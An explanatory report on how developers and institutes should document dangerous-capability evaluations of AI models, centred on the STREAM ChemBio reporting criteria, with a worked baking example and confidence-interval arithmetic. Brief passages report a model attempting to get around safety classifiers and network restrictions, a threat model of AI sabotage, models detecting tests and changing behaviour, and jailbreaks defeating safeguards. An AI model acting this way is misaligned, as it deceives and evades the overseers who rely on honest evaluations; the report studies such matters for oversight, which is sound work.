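# Documentation standards for dangerous-capability assessments and threat-trend claims

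## Capability claims, threat claims and the documents that carry them

A dangerous-capability assessment is a judgment about whether an AI system could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by guiding the production of a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. AI developers publish these assessments when they release models, and government institutes publish their own. Intelligence agencies, security firms and journalists draw on both when they write about how the threat is changing. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, so they depend on the testers' record of which model they used, what they asked of it, what they compared the result with, and how they reached their conclusion about danger. Documentation standards are rules about what that record has to contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga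 and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and other outsiders need this evidence to avoid excessive caution as much as insufficient caution.

### What goes into a test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would help cause severe harm. Many are sets of questions. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of ProtocolQA, FutureHouse's benchmark on laboratory protocols. It changed the multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues cite this case because a reader who knows the published benchmark cannot tell what changed unless the developer documents it.

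A test should be based on a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what route, and what the AI system would add. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 sets out two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, get significant help from the AI system in obtaining and deploying a known type of weapon. In CB-2, a well-resourced team develops a new weapon, using the AI system in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. A quiz on known procedures provides evidence about CB-1 but little about CB-2, for which Anthropic used tasks such as designing RNA sequences.

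A score also needs a baseline to compare it with. A model's score of 60 per cent on a virology quiz would deserve attention if specialists averaged 40 per cent, but much less if second-year students averaged 70 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues describe model reports that place a model "above human average" without specifying the humans' level of expertise.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. A controlled trial measures it directly by comparing a group that uses the model with one that uses, say, only internet search. For its Claude 4 report, Anthropic ran a controlled trial on planning and acquiring bioweapons. Graders can also estimate uplift by judging how people would have done without the model, which a controlled trial would measure. According to the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and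 Mythos 5.2*, graders judged that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days.

The date of the baseline matters too. Under CB-2, the team would "otherwise" have to recruit a specialist. A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Each new model may add only a little compared with the previous one, but a comparison with 2023 includes all the small gains since then.

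Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training for a task) that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* concluded that it probably could not yet do so. But the testers could not fine-tune the model, and they did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *GPT-4* thought the lack of fine-tuning might be the most important gap. The tests showed that the model did not succeed with light elicitation, which is a weaker finding than that it could not succeed.

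Safeguards are refusal training, filters and other measures that limit what a deployed model will do. The same model can produce very different results depending on its safeguards. Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same underlying Anthropic model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI often drew on an early version of GPT-4 with minimal safeguards when discussing the model's risks. Anthropic's card for Opus 5, by contrast, reports results from the final model with safeguards on unless it specifies otherwise. Either choice is defensible if the reader knows about it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if a developer reports only results with safeguards on, the model will look less dangerous than it may prove once someone finds a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards.

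### Capability, threat and risk

Capability is what a system can do. A threat is an actor with intent, access and means, and risk is the likelihood of harm together with its size. For example, a model with strong knowledge of virology has a capability. A group that wants to spread a pathogen and has access to the model and a laboratory is a threat. The size of the risk also depends on how likely the group is to succeed and how many people would fall ill.

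A single document can report a dangerous capability and still rate the risk as low. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but puts the catastrophic risk from them at "low but still not negligible", because real-time filters, access controls and other protections make it harder for an attacker to use them. The capability judgment rests on tests of the model and the risk judgment on the strength of the protections, so a reader can accept either one and doubt the other.

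The scheme fits human misuse best. Anthropic also assesses a threat model in which a misaligned AI system, one that behaves in ways its developers don't intend, carries out sabotage itself. The system is then the actor, and testers have to find out what it tends to do as well as what it can do.

Claims also differ in the time they cover. A level claim is about how capable a system is, or how large a threat is, at one time, such as "Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold". Many level claims are partly precautionary. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it decided to "treat" the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, which activated the matching safeguards (*ChatGPT agent System Card*). Such a statement records a decision, and the evidence behind it may fall well short of proof.

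A trend claim is a claim that a capability or threat is rising, falling or accelerating. In 2023, OpenAI judged that GPT-4's cybersecurity capabilities were not vastly superior to those of earlier models, but that the model continued a trend of potentially lowering the cost of some steps in a cyberattack. The first judgment compares levels of capability, while the trend claim is about attackers' costs, which a test of the model alone does not measure.

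A trend claim also needs the same criterion at the start and end of the period. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Two findings of "not crossed", one under each wording, would not show whether the capability had risen in between.

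### Five claims in one sentence

The sentence "the threat of AI-enabled attacks is growing" can mean at least five things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Models are more able | Scores of successive models on the same test, with comparable elicitation and the same safeguards on or off |
| More people have access | Release dates, prices, user numbers, downloadable models, and the safeguards that each group of users meets |
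| More actors try | Counts of actors and their attempts over time, with a constant method of detection and a record of how much activity the observers watched |
| More attempts succeed | Outcomes of failed as well as successful attempts, against comparable targets |
| More harm results | Losses, injuries or outages over time, and an estimate of what would have happened without AI |

The best model can improve without giving the public any new capabilities. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which scored roughly 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, with wide error bars. Anthropic had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Access can also widen when the best model has not improved. Opus 5 is well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws, but users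 at every access level can use it to search source code for vulnerabilities, because Anthropic dropped one restriction for Opus 5 that it had placed on Fable 5.

Wider access does not necessarily mean more attackers. Most people with an account have no wish to attack anyone, and those who do may stay with tools they know. Recorded attempts can rise simply because there is more traffic to monitor. For example, Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These attempts were the model's own misbehaviour, not the work of human attackers, but they illustrate the problem. If the true rate were a constant one in 100,000, ten million completions would yield 100 cases and a hundred million would yield 1,000. A chart of cases would show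 a tenfold rise even though the behaviour had become no more frequent.

"More attempts succeed" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the number of successes or to the share of attempts that succeed. If attempts rise from 1,000 to 3,000 while the success rate falls from 2% to 1%, successes still rise from 20 to 30. Test scores are not enough to establish either kind of increase, since real targets have defenders who patch systems, monitor them and use AI themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative about much beyond the settings of the test.

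Finally, harm depends on what the attacker gained access to and how fast the victim recovered. Assessing how much of that harm the AI system caused also requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. A fraudster who drafts an email with a chatbot might have sent much the same email anyway, in which case the chatbot did not add to the loss.

Some simple bookkeeping ties the last four claims together. Let N be the number of people with access, a the average number of attempts per person, s the share of attempts that succeed and h the average harm per success. Total harm is then

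H = N × a × s × h.

The formula has no separate term for capability, which affects H through the existing factors by leading more people to try, raising the success rate or increasing the damage. If N doubles and s halves while a and h stay the same, H does not change. Evidence about one factor is therefore not enough to determine H when the others are unknown.

Reassuring claims face the same difficulty. Harm can stay flat while models improve quickly, because safeguards hold or because attackers are slow to adopt new tools. For a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, H is zero until the first event, so analysts have to rely on tests and threat models. The absence of past events is weak evidence that models lack the capability.

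### Who writes the documents, and for whom

The most common source of capability claims is the model report, also called a model card or system card, which a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks. The developer's own staff write it, usually for release day, and its readers are customers, researchers, journalists and officials. In some jurisdictions it also helps the developer meet legal duties. Outside testers contribute, but Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house. Examples in these reports may be unrepresentative. OpenAI warned that those in the GPT-4 card were cherry-picked to illustrate particular concerns, so they show that a behaviour occurs but not how often.

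*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a document of one or two pages for each released model, giving its intended uses and its performance broken down by attributes such as age, race and sex. Its worked examples were detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the next step, the system card, on the argument that risk arises from data, model and product together. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 card took inspiration from both forms and drew on more than 50 experts. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* then included third-party assessments and evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, the company's own scheme of danger thresholds.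 For Gemini 4, Google published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety and security report, by Zvi Mowshowitz's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Coverage has been uneven, however. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

A developer's risk report covers the company's models together. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and the report goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The public version is redacted, and the one from August 2026 ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the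 research centre GovAI values these reports for their transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

The threat models named in a company's policy determine what its risk report covers. Anthropic's policy names four, and offensive cyber is not among them. The August report therefore has no cyber chapter and no formal cyber rating, although rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes cyber as the heaviest driver of change in the document. Coverage of the report left most of this out. The Axios headline had "AI risks rising", and an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards is titled *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). Anthropic did raise its rating for alignment risk. The July card for Opus 5 rated it "very low", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 confirms that the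 August report rated it "low". The ratings for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons stayed at "low", and there was no cyber rating to raise. The OECD entry also shows that a monitor can log the publication of a report, so a count of entries is not a count of attacks.

Developers' threat-intelligence reports start from observed use. A company's investigators describe accounts they caught misusing its models, how those users worked and what the company did about it. They write chiefly for security professionals, other platforms and officials. Such a report is good evidence that some actors tried to misuse the models, but it cannot cover attempts the investigators missed.

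Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models to inform their own governments and publish some of the results. Developers publish other results in their own documents. The Opus 5 card, for example, has a section on the institute's cyber-range tests, which use simulated networks. Test conditions can differ greatly from ordinary use. In one evaluation of Mythos 5, the institute removed the normal safeguards and deliberately gave the model internet access, according to rud.is.

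National intelligence and cybersecurity agencies write intelligence assessments mainly for ministers, commanders and officials, and sometimes release an unclassified version. The full sentence about a growing threat fits best in these assessments, because the analysts can consider what models do alongside what they know of hostile actors' plans. But agencies also have to protect their sources, so a reader of the public version usually cannot tell whether the analysts have good evidence for all five claims or for only one.

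## What the report of a single evaluation should contain

An AI developer can publish far more about its own tests than an intelligence agency can about its sources. STREAM lists what to publish about tests that use chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues, whose affiliations include GovAI, Stanford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, released version 1 in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

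Each criterion has a "minimum", which earns partial credit, and a fuller description of what earns "full credit". All the required information has to appear in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for human scores that a benchmark's designers published in their own paper unless it repeats them in the model report. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place.

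Here is an invented entry about baking that would fail nearly every criterion:

> Larch 2 scored 71% on our internal baking test, in line with experts. We judge the risk to be low.

A reader cannot tell which skill the developer tested, who the experts were, or why a model that matches them poses a low risk.

### The six groups of criteria

**Threat relevance** connects the test to a threat model. At minimum, the developer names the capability that the test measures and describes the type of actor, the route to harm and the AI capabilities that would help. For full credit, the developer also explains why the test suits that capability and notes any major differences from real conditions. Without these details, a reader might take a high score on textbook biology as evidence that a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

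The developer also has to explain how much the score can prove. At minimum, it must state whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. If the test plays little part in the safety assessment, saying so is enough for full credit. Otherwise the developer has to give and justify the relevant score ranges, such as a threshold below which it rules out the capability. It also has to disclose whether it chose them before or after running the test, because a developer that picks the threshold afterwards can always set it just above the model's score.

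This group also requires a sample question and answer, which often convey a test's difficulty better than a description does. The developer may black out dangerous details, but for full credit must say whether the sample is typical, since an unusually hard question makes the whole test look harder than it was.

**Test construction and grading** has nine criteria. The developer gives the number of questions and, if it used only part of a longer test, explains how it chose them. It also describes the answer format, which can change a score a great deal. If a question has five options and exactly one is right, a guesser succeeds 20% of the time. If one or more options can be right and the test-taker has to select exactly the right ones, there are 31 possible answers, and a guesser succeeds about 3% of the time. For full credit, the developer has to flag and justify any departure from the scoring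 or method that an outside designer recommended.

The answer key matters as much as the questions. At minimum, the report states who wrote the key and what qualified them. For full credit, it also states whether anyone checked the key. Errors in a key can hold every model's score well below 100%, and readers may then mistake a flaw in the test for a limit of the models.

Tests with written answers need graders, and the criteria differ for human graders and AI models. For human graders, the minimum covers their qualifications, their instructions, whether they knew if a person or a model had written an answer, and whether they largely agreed. Full credit also requires their number, how the developer recruited them, how they settled disagreements, and a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For an automated grader,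 the developer names the model, describes its instructions and discloses whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts or another grader. Grading errors can bias results in either direction. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from their own model family and marked them more generously, which would overstate a capability. A rigid marking scheme that rejects correct answers in unfamiliar units would understate it.

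**Elicitation** has three criteria: the version tested, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods the testers used to draw out the model's abilities. Listing the methods meets the minimum, but full credit requires much more detail, including the prompts if possible, the limits on computing time, any data used for fine-tuning, and how hard the testers tried to get around the safeguards. If they tested only an early version, they have to estimate how it differs from the released one. These details help a reader tell whether the model could not do a task or the testers did not try hard enough to draw out the ability. Testers also can't assume that a version without safeguards will score higher. On two chemical and biological tests, one OpenAI model did better with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its skills.

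**Model performance** covers the results. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the best score to be the most useful figures in most cases. In one of their invented examples, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. The average alone would hide the model's occasional expert-level answers, when a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm, and the best run alone would make a rare success look normal. The minimum includes a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. The developer also reports how results changed when it varied an important condition, such as access to tools, or says that it did not test this. In another invented example, better supporting software, a larger computing budget and choosing the best of five answers raise the score from 47.3% to 63.7%. A developer that could report only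 one of these scores could pick the one that suited its argument.

**Baseline performance** provides a comparison for the model's score. If people took the test, the developer reports their number, qualifications, scores, time limit and permitted resources. For full credit, it also reports how it recruited and motivated them, the uncertainty of their scores and any differences between their test and the model's. A poor human baseline can exaggerate danger, because experts who are rushed or bored are easier for a model to beat.

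A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. Good reasons include legal restrictions, or earlier models that already far outperformed experts. A panel of specialists could instead decide which scores would be worrying, and the developer of a less advanced model could show that a stronger one scores higher. But when models are compared with other models, small gains can add up unnoticed, which McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting". A fixed baseline, such as Anthropic's 2023 example, avoids this problem.

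**Results interpretation** is the last group, and a developer can cover it once for the whole model report. At minimum, the developer states its conclusions about capability and risk and what it did as a result. For full credit, it also explains how much each test contributed to those conclusions and what other evidence counted. The developer also describes what results would have changed those conclusions and, for full credit, discloses whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

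The remaining criteria in this group cover time and disagreement. The developer must predict how better elicitation might raise performance over the next three to six months, and also over the next 12 to 24 months if it will release the model for download. It reports how much time staff had to consider the results before release, because a verdict reached in a few hours deserves less trust than one that took two weeks. It also reports notable disagreements and how it handled them. If there were none, it must say so and, for full credit, explain how it would have handled them.

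### The baking entry, rewritten

The middle column of this table would earn the baking entry partial credit. With the additions on the right, it would earn full credit.

| Group | Partial credit | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | A beginner with a home oven might use Larch 2 to win the bread prize at a county show. The test measures the ability to diagnose failed loaves. A low score would be strong evidence that Larch 2 lacks it. Sample question: a loaf rose well, but the crust is dark and the inside gummy. Why? Answer: the oven was too hot. | Most beginners fail at diagnosis, but the test leaves out the handling of dough. A score below 50%, the average of first-year baking students, rules the ability out. A higher score calls for further tests. We set this threshold before the test. The sample question is of average difficulty. |
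| Test construction and grading | There were 120 questions with short written answers. Two professional bakers from Northfield College wrote the key. An AI model, Alder 3, graded the answers against it, and two other bakers checked its grades. | An answer needed both the fault and the remedy to earn its point. A fifth baker reviewed the key, and we dropped four ambiguous questions from the original 124. Alder 3 was unmodified. It graded each answer three times, and the majority counted. Prompt: "Give one point if the answer names the fault and the remedy in the key." On a random tenth of the answers, its agreement with the bakers was high (Cohen's kappa 0.85). |
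| Elicitation | We tested the version released on 3 March, with all safeguards on, and did not try to get around them. Larch 2 had short instructions, web search and no other tools or supporting software. It gave one answer per question in each run. | Larch 2 refused no questions, so we had no refusals to get around. We refined the instructions, printed below, on 20 separate practice questions. Each answer had a limit of 8,000 tokens (word fragments). The temperature, a setting for randomness, was 1. We did no fine-tuning. |
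| Model performance | The mean score was 71% (95% confidence interval 64–78%). Without web search it was 66%. | We did ten runs, and the best scored 75%. We lead with the mean because a beginner needs sound advice on every loaf. The interval without web search was 59–73%. |
| Baseline performance | Twelve professional bakers with at least five years' experience averaged 78%. They had six hours and could use books and the internet, but no AI. | The 95% confidence interval was 72–84%. We report the mean to match the model's. All twelve came from one regional trade association, so they may share habits. They answered the same questions on paper, for an hourly fee and a bonus for high scores, and spent about two and a half minutes on each. |
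| Results interpretation | Larch 2 may diagnose loaves at expert level, so we have advised the show to add a live baking round. A score below 50% would have led us to the opposite conclusion. Better prompting may raise the score within six months and strengthen the case for a live round. Staff had over a week to discuss the results. One tester disagreed with the conclusion. | This test carried the most weight, and a small trial with beginners carried some. We lodged our interpretation with the show's committee on 2 February, before testing. We expect prompting to add about five points, as it did for Larch 1, and the next model, due in autumn, to match the bakers. Staff had nine working days. The tester who disagreed thought that written answers overstate what a beginner could do. The head of testing reviewed the objection and kept the conclusion. |

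The full version undermines the original claim of low risk. A score of 71% is far above the threshold for ruling the ability out, and the model's confidence interval overlaps the bakers'. The developer might still be able to defend a low risk rating, for example because few beginners enter the show, but it would have to make that argument openly.

### How the scoring works

A grader gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. Half a point requires all of the minimum information, and a full point also requires all or most of the remaining information. Extra detail usually can't make up for missing minimum information. For example, a developer that reports the number of runs but no measure of uncertainty scores zero on that criterion.

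Graders mark the first five groups separately for every evaluation in a model report. At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any single evaluation, because some are alternatives. A test has either human or automated graders, and either a human baseline or a substitute.

Every criterion carries the same weight, so a total doesn't show which criteria a report meets. A report scores 11.5 points if it gets half credit on all 23 criteria, or if it gets full credit on 11, half credit on one and none on the other 11. Those last 11 could include every criterion on elicitation and baselines. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if the developer fully satisfies every criterion.

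Even a perfect STREAM score is no evidence that a model is safe, because STREAM grades reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it directly to judge a model's safety. It doesn't grade the quality of the test either. Suppose the answer key for the baking test had come from two bakers and nobody had reviewed it. The developer could still earn the full point for the key by stating the bakers' qualifications and disclosing that nobody reviewed it, so readers would know about this weakness in the test.

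### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so none could have written to its criteria.

For most evaluations, two analysts graded each criterion independently and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then met to settle differences, by consensus where possible and by majority vote in a few cases. For lack of time, only one analyst first assessed the Gemini report, but all three reviewed it together. The researchers sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams and considered any disagreements before finalising the results. The replies were a useful check because all three researchers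 had helped write STREAM and might overlook whatever it omits.

Reed and colleagues took the best example of each practice from any report and found that the companies had at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, including eight in full. None of the reports met the other seven. Individual evaluations scored much lower than this composite. OpenAI's entry on ProtocolQA, a laboratory benchmark it converted to open-ended questions, at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, but its entry on long-form biological risk questions met only 8 of 22. Anthropic's best entry for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. These counts treat partly met criteria the same as fully met ones, so they overstate how well all three companies did.

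The developers' reports had different gaps. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Each could have improved its report by including what another had included, and in many cases the missing number was already in the benchmark's original paper.

The seven unmet criteria may be harder to satisfy. They included sample questions, full details of elicitation and concrete conditions that would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so a reader couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may worry about helping attackers, giving away commercial secrets or letting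 test questions leak into training data, and recommend publishing a single redacted question and showing sensitive elicitation details to an independent party that can vouch for them.

Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. But Reed and colleagues found no explanation of how the results together would have led to a higher risk rating. They accept that a company may prefer an overall judgment to a fixed formula, and ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk, which the company could revise as new evidence came in.

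These findings don't show how good reporting is in 2026. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports of the period, so reporting across the industry was probably worse at the time. But they also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### How an answer format hid progress in virology

The check also revealed a case where one line of documentation changes the meaning of a result. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests whether models can find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question. Both o1 and its successor o3 scored 59%, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that progress in this area had stalled.

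SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that required them to identify every correct choice. This time o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may be saturated, meaning that a better model no longer gets a better score.

The two sets of results differ in more than format. OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio ran its own tests later. The figures therefore can't prove that the format hid the improvement, although that is the most likely explanation. OpenAI had also disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. But the report did not include a warning about how the easier format might affect the comparison. OpenAI gave a clear explanation of this kind for its changes to ProtocolQA.

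Reed and colleagues ran into the same problem when they added expert scores to a chart of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six tests to show why baselines matter. Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. However, the experts took the virology test in the harder format, while Gemini took the single-answer version. The comparison on that test therefore favors Gemini, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge in a note to the chart.

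### The danger of superficial compliance

A developer under pressure to release a model could fill in a checklist with vague sentences and present its score as proof of rigour. McCaslin and colleagues therefore made resistance to superficial compliance one of their four design goals. They dropped items with no clear value to outside reviewers and replaced broad prompts with specific ones. A developer could have answered "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with a stock phrase, but must give a definite answer when asked whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, even though that answer sometimes reflects badly on the developer.

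This is a good reply to the worry about empty language, but developers can still game the standard in other ways. Several criteria give full credit for explaining why something was skipped. For example, a developer that never compared its automated grader with human experts can earn the point with a brief explanation. That makes sense for a standard that grades disclosure, but it means a test with almost no quality control could get a high total score.

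Other failures can't be seen from outside. Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, such as when testers noticed that participants were poorly motivated. If a developer doesn't mention the problem, a grader has no reason to deduct a point. McCaslin and colleagues concede that poor compliance with such criteria will often be hard to observe. A grader also can't tell whether the reported information is true. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars as a warning from another industry, and a reporting checklist alone would not have exposed that fraud.

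The scoring also depends on judgment. McCaslin and colleagues tried to minimize this by having five people score two model reports with a draft, then clarifying the wording. Reed and colleagues still found some subjective judgment unavoidable when they applied the finished version. The written reasons for each grade are therefore more useful than the total, because a reader can disagree with them one at a time.

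Strict requirements could discourage developers from reporting at all. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid asking for much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves, and they supply a three-page template. Many criteria take only a few sentences to answer, as in the baking entry, but the work those sentences describe, such as recruiting twelve experts, takes more effort.

### Other guidance

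STREAM is a standard for the finished report, while government bodies have concentrated more on how to run the test. In January 2026 a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems. It is not limited to chemistry and biology, so it applies to many evaluators whom STREAM does not address.

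The comment period for the draft closed on 31 March 2026. In July, guidance from an international network of government institutes still linked to the initial draft, which suggests that NIST had not issued a final version by then.

That guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is the network's first best-practice document.

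Its most useful addition to STREAM is a set of working records. Evaluators should note every change to their prompts or settings, why they made it and how it affected the results, including changes they later discarded. They should also keep the full logs of the model's answers and of any automated grader, along with the model version, the company serving the model and the exact version of the test code. Without these records, a published entry would be hard to audit even if it met every STREAM criterion.

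The network also recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, refine their prompts on 70–80% of the total, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Otherwise they might tune their prompts to the questions used for the final score. For the baking test, a 25% share would leave 30 of the 120 questions for the final score and roughly double the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. Under STREAM, the developer would have to disclose that the final score used only 30 questions and how it chose them.

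The guidance also covers the possibility that a model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which has no separate criterion in STREAM. If the model's answers mention being tested, evaluators should report this and discuss how it affects the result. The network adds that the absence of such a mention doesn't prove the model failed to detect the test.

The network's guidance leaves out the interpretation of results, which is the subject of STREAM's entire last group. An evaluator could follow the guidance closely and still publish a score without concluding anything about danger. The guidance also excludes uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

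EvalCards, proposed by Dhar and colleagues, is much broader and less detailed. After reviewing 68 papers on evaluation reporting, they designed a short summary for general-purpose models. It lists the types of input and the languages tested, then gives each benchmark score with its metric and prompting method. It also has room for safety tests and third-party risk assessments. But the preliminary card has no dedicated fields for threat models, thresholds, human baselines or confidence intervals, so it would not be enough on its own to document a dangerous-capability evaluation.

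Its best idea is that developers should provide a form for challenging their published claims, name the team that handles challenges, and publish deadlines for a response. STREAM helps outsiders find weak claims but includes no procedure for getting them corrected.

Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three models to see what was missing. The developers of OLMo 2 had published only a single safety average across six datasets, so readers could not tell how the model did on any particular risk. Google's release blog for Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned an internal safety review but gave no concrete findings. It is still unknown whether the cards help people make better decisions. Dhar and colleagues call for studies of whether readers can find the test conditions and spot unsupported claims. Such studies would be just as valuable for STREAM.

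Uplift studies remain the largest gap, because version 1 of STREAM offers only preliminary advice on them, based on interviews with people who had run such studies. Uplift studies need extra documentation because they test people as well as models. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they must explain why their volunteers are a reasonable substitute. Researchers may also replace a dangerous pathogen with a harmless one, or compress months of learning into a few days, and each change makes the result harder to apply to a real threat. Until the field has its own standard, McCaslin and colleagues point researchers to clinical-trial guidelines such as CONSORT.

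A benchmark score can easily be mistaken for a measurement of uplift. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the NIST centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. That figure describes the models' answers, and measuring uplift directly would require a trial with novices. In November the centre asked for public comments on a draft about uplift evaluations, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

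## Recording test conditions and statistical uncertainty

The 67% on DualChem depends on which 600 questions Scale AI chose and on how its testers ran the models. Statistical methods can estimate how far a score might move with a different choice of similar questions, but readers also need a record of the test conditions, because those methods can't estimate the effect of tools or budgets that nobody tried.

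### Computing a confidence interval

If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, it might score higher or lower on another 100 questions of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the score. If testers repeatedly drew new questions and recalculated the interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

The simplest method starts from the standard error, which measures how much scores typically vary from one set of questions to the next. For a success rate p on n questions it is

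standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.83 and n = 100, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 90%.

This shortcut fails on small tests and at extreme scores. A model that got 100 out of 100 would have a standard error of zero, which would imply that it could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate at which 83 correct answers out of 100 would be unsurprising. The lowest such rate is 74.5%, where the standard error would be 4.4 points and a score of 83% would be just at the edge of the expected range. The highest is 89.1%. This interval, about 74% to 89%, matches the one in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department that recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

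Small tests produce wide confidence intervals. Anthropic's private set on biological weapons had 33 questions. With that many, a score near 50% has a standard error of 8.7 points and a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 17 points, so the true rate could plausibly be a third or two-thirds. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions, and a margin of 5 points would require about 385.

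### Comparing two models

ISED also considers a second model that scores 87 out of 100, and notes that it may be no better than the first because their confidence intervals overlap. The conclusion is right, but overlap is a poor test. For example, scores of 80 and 91 have overlapping Wilson intervals (71–87% and 84–95%), but the interval for the difference between them is about 1 to 21 points, which excludes zero. Testers should compute the interval for the difference instead of checking for overlap.

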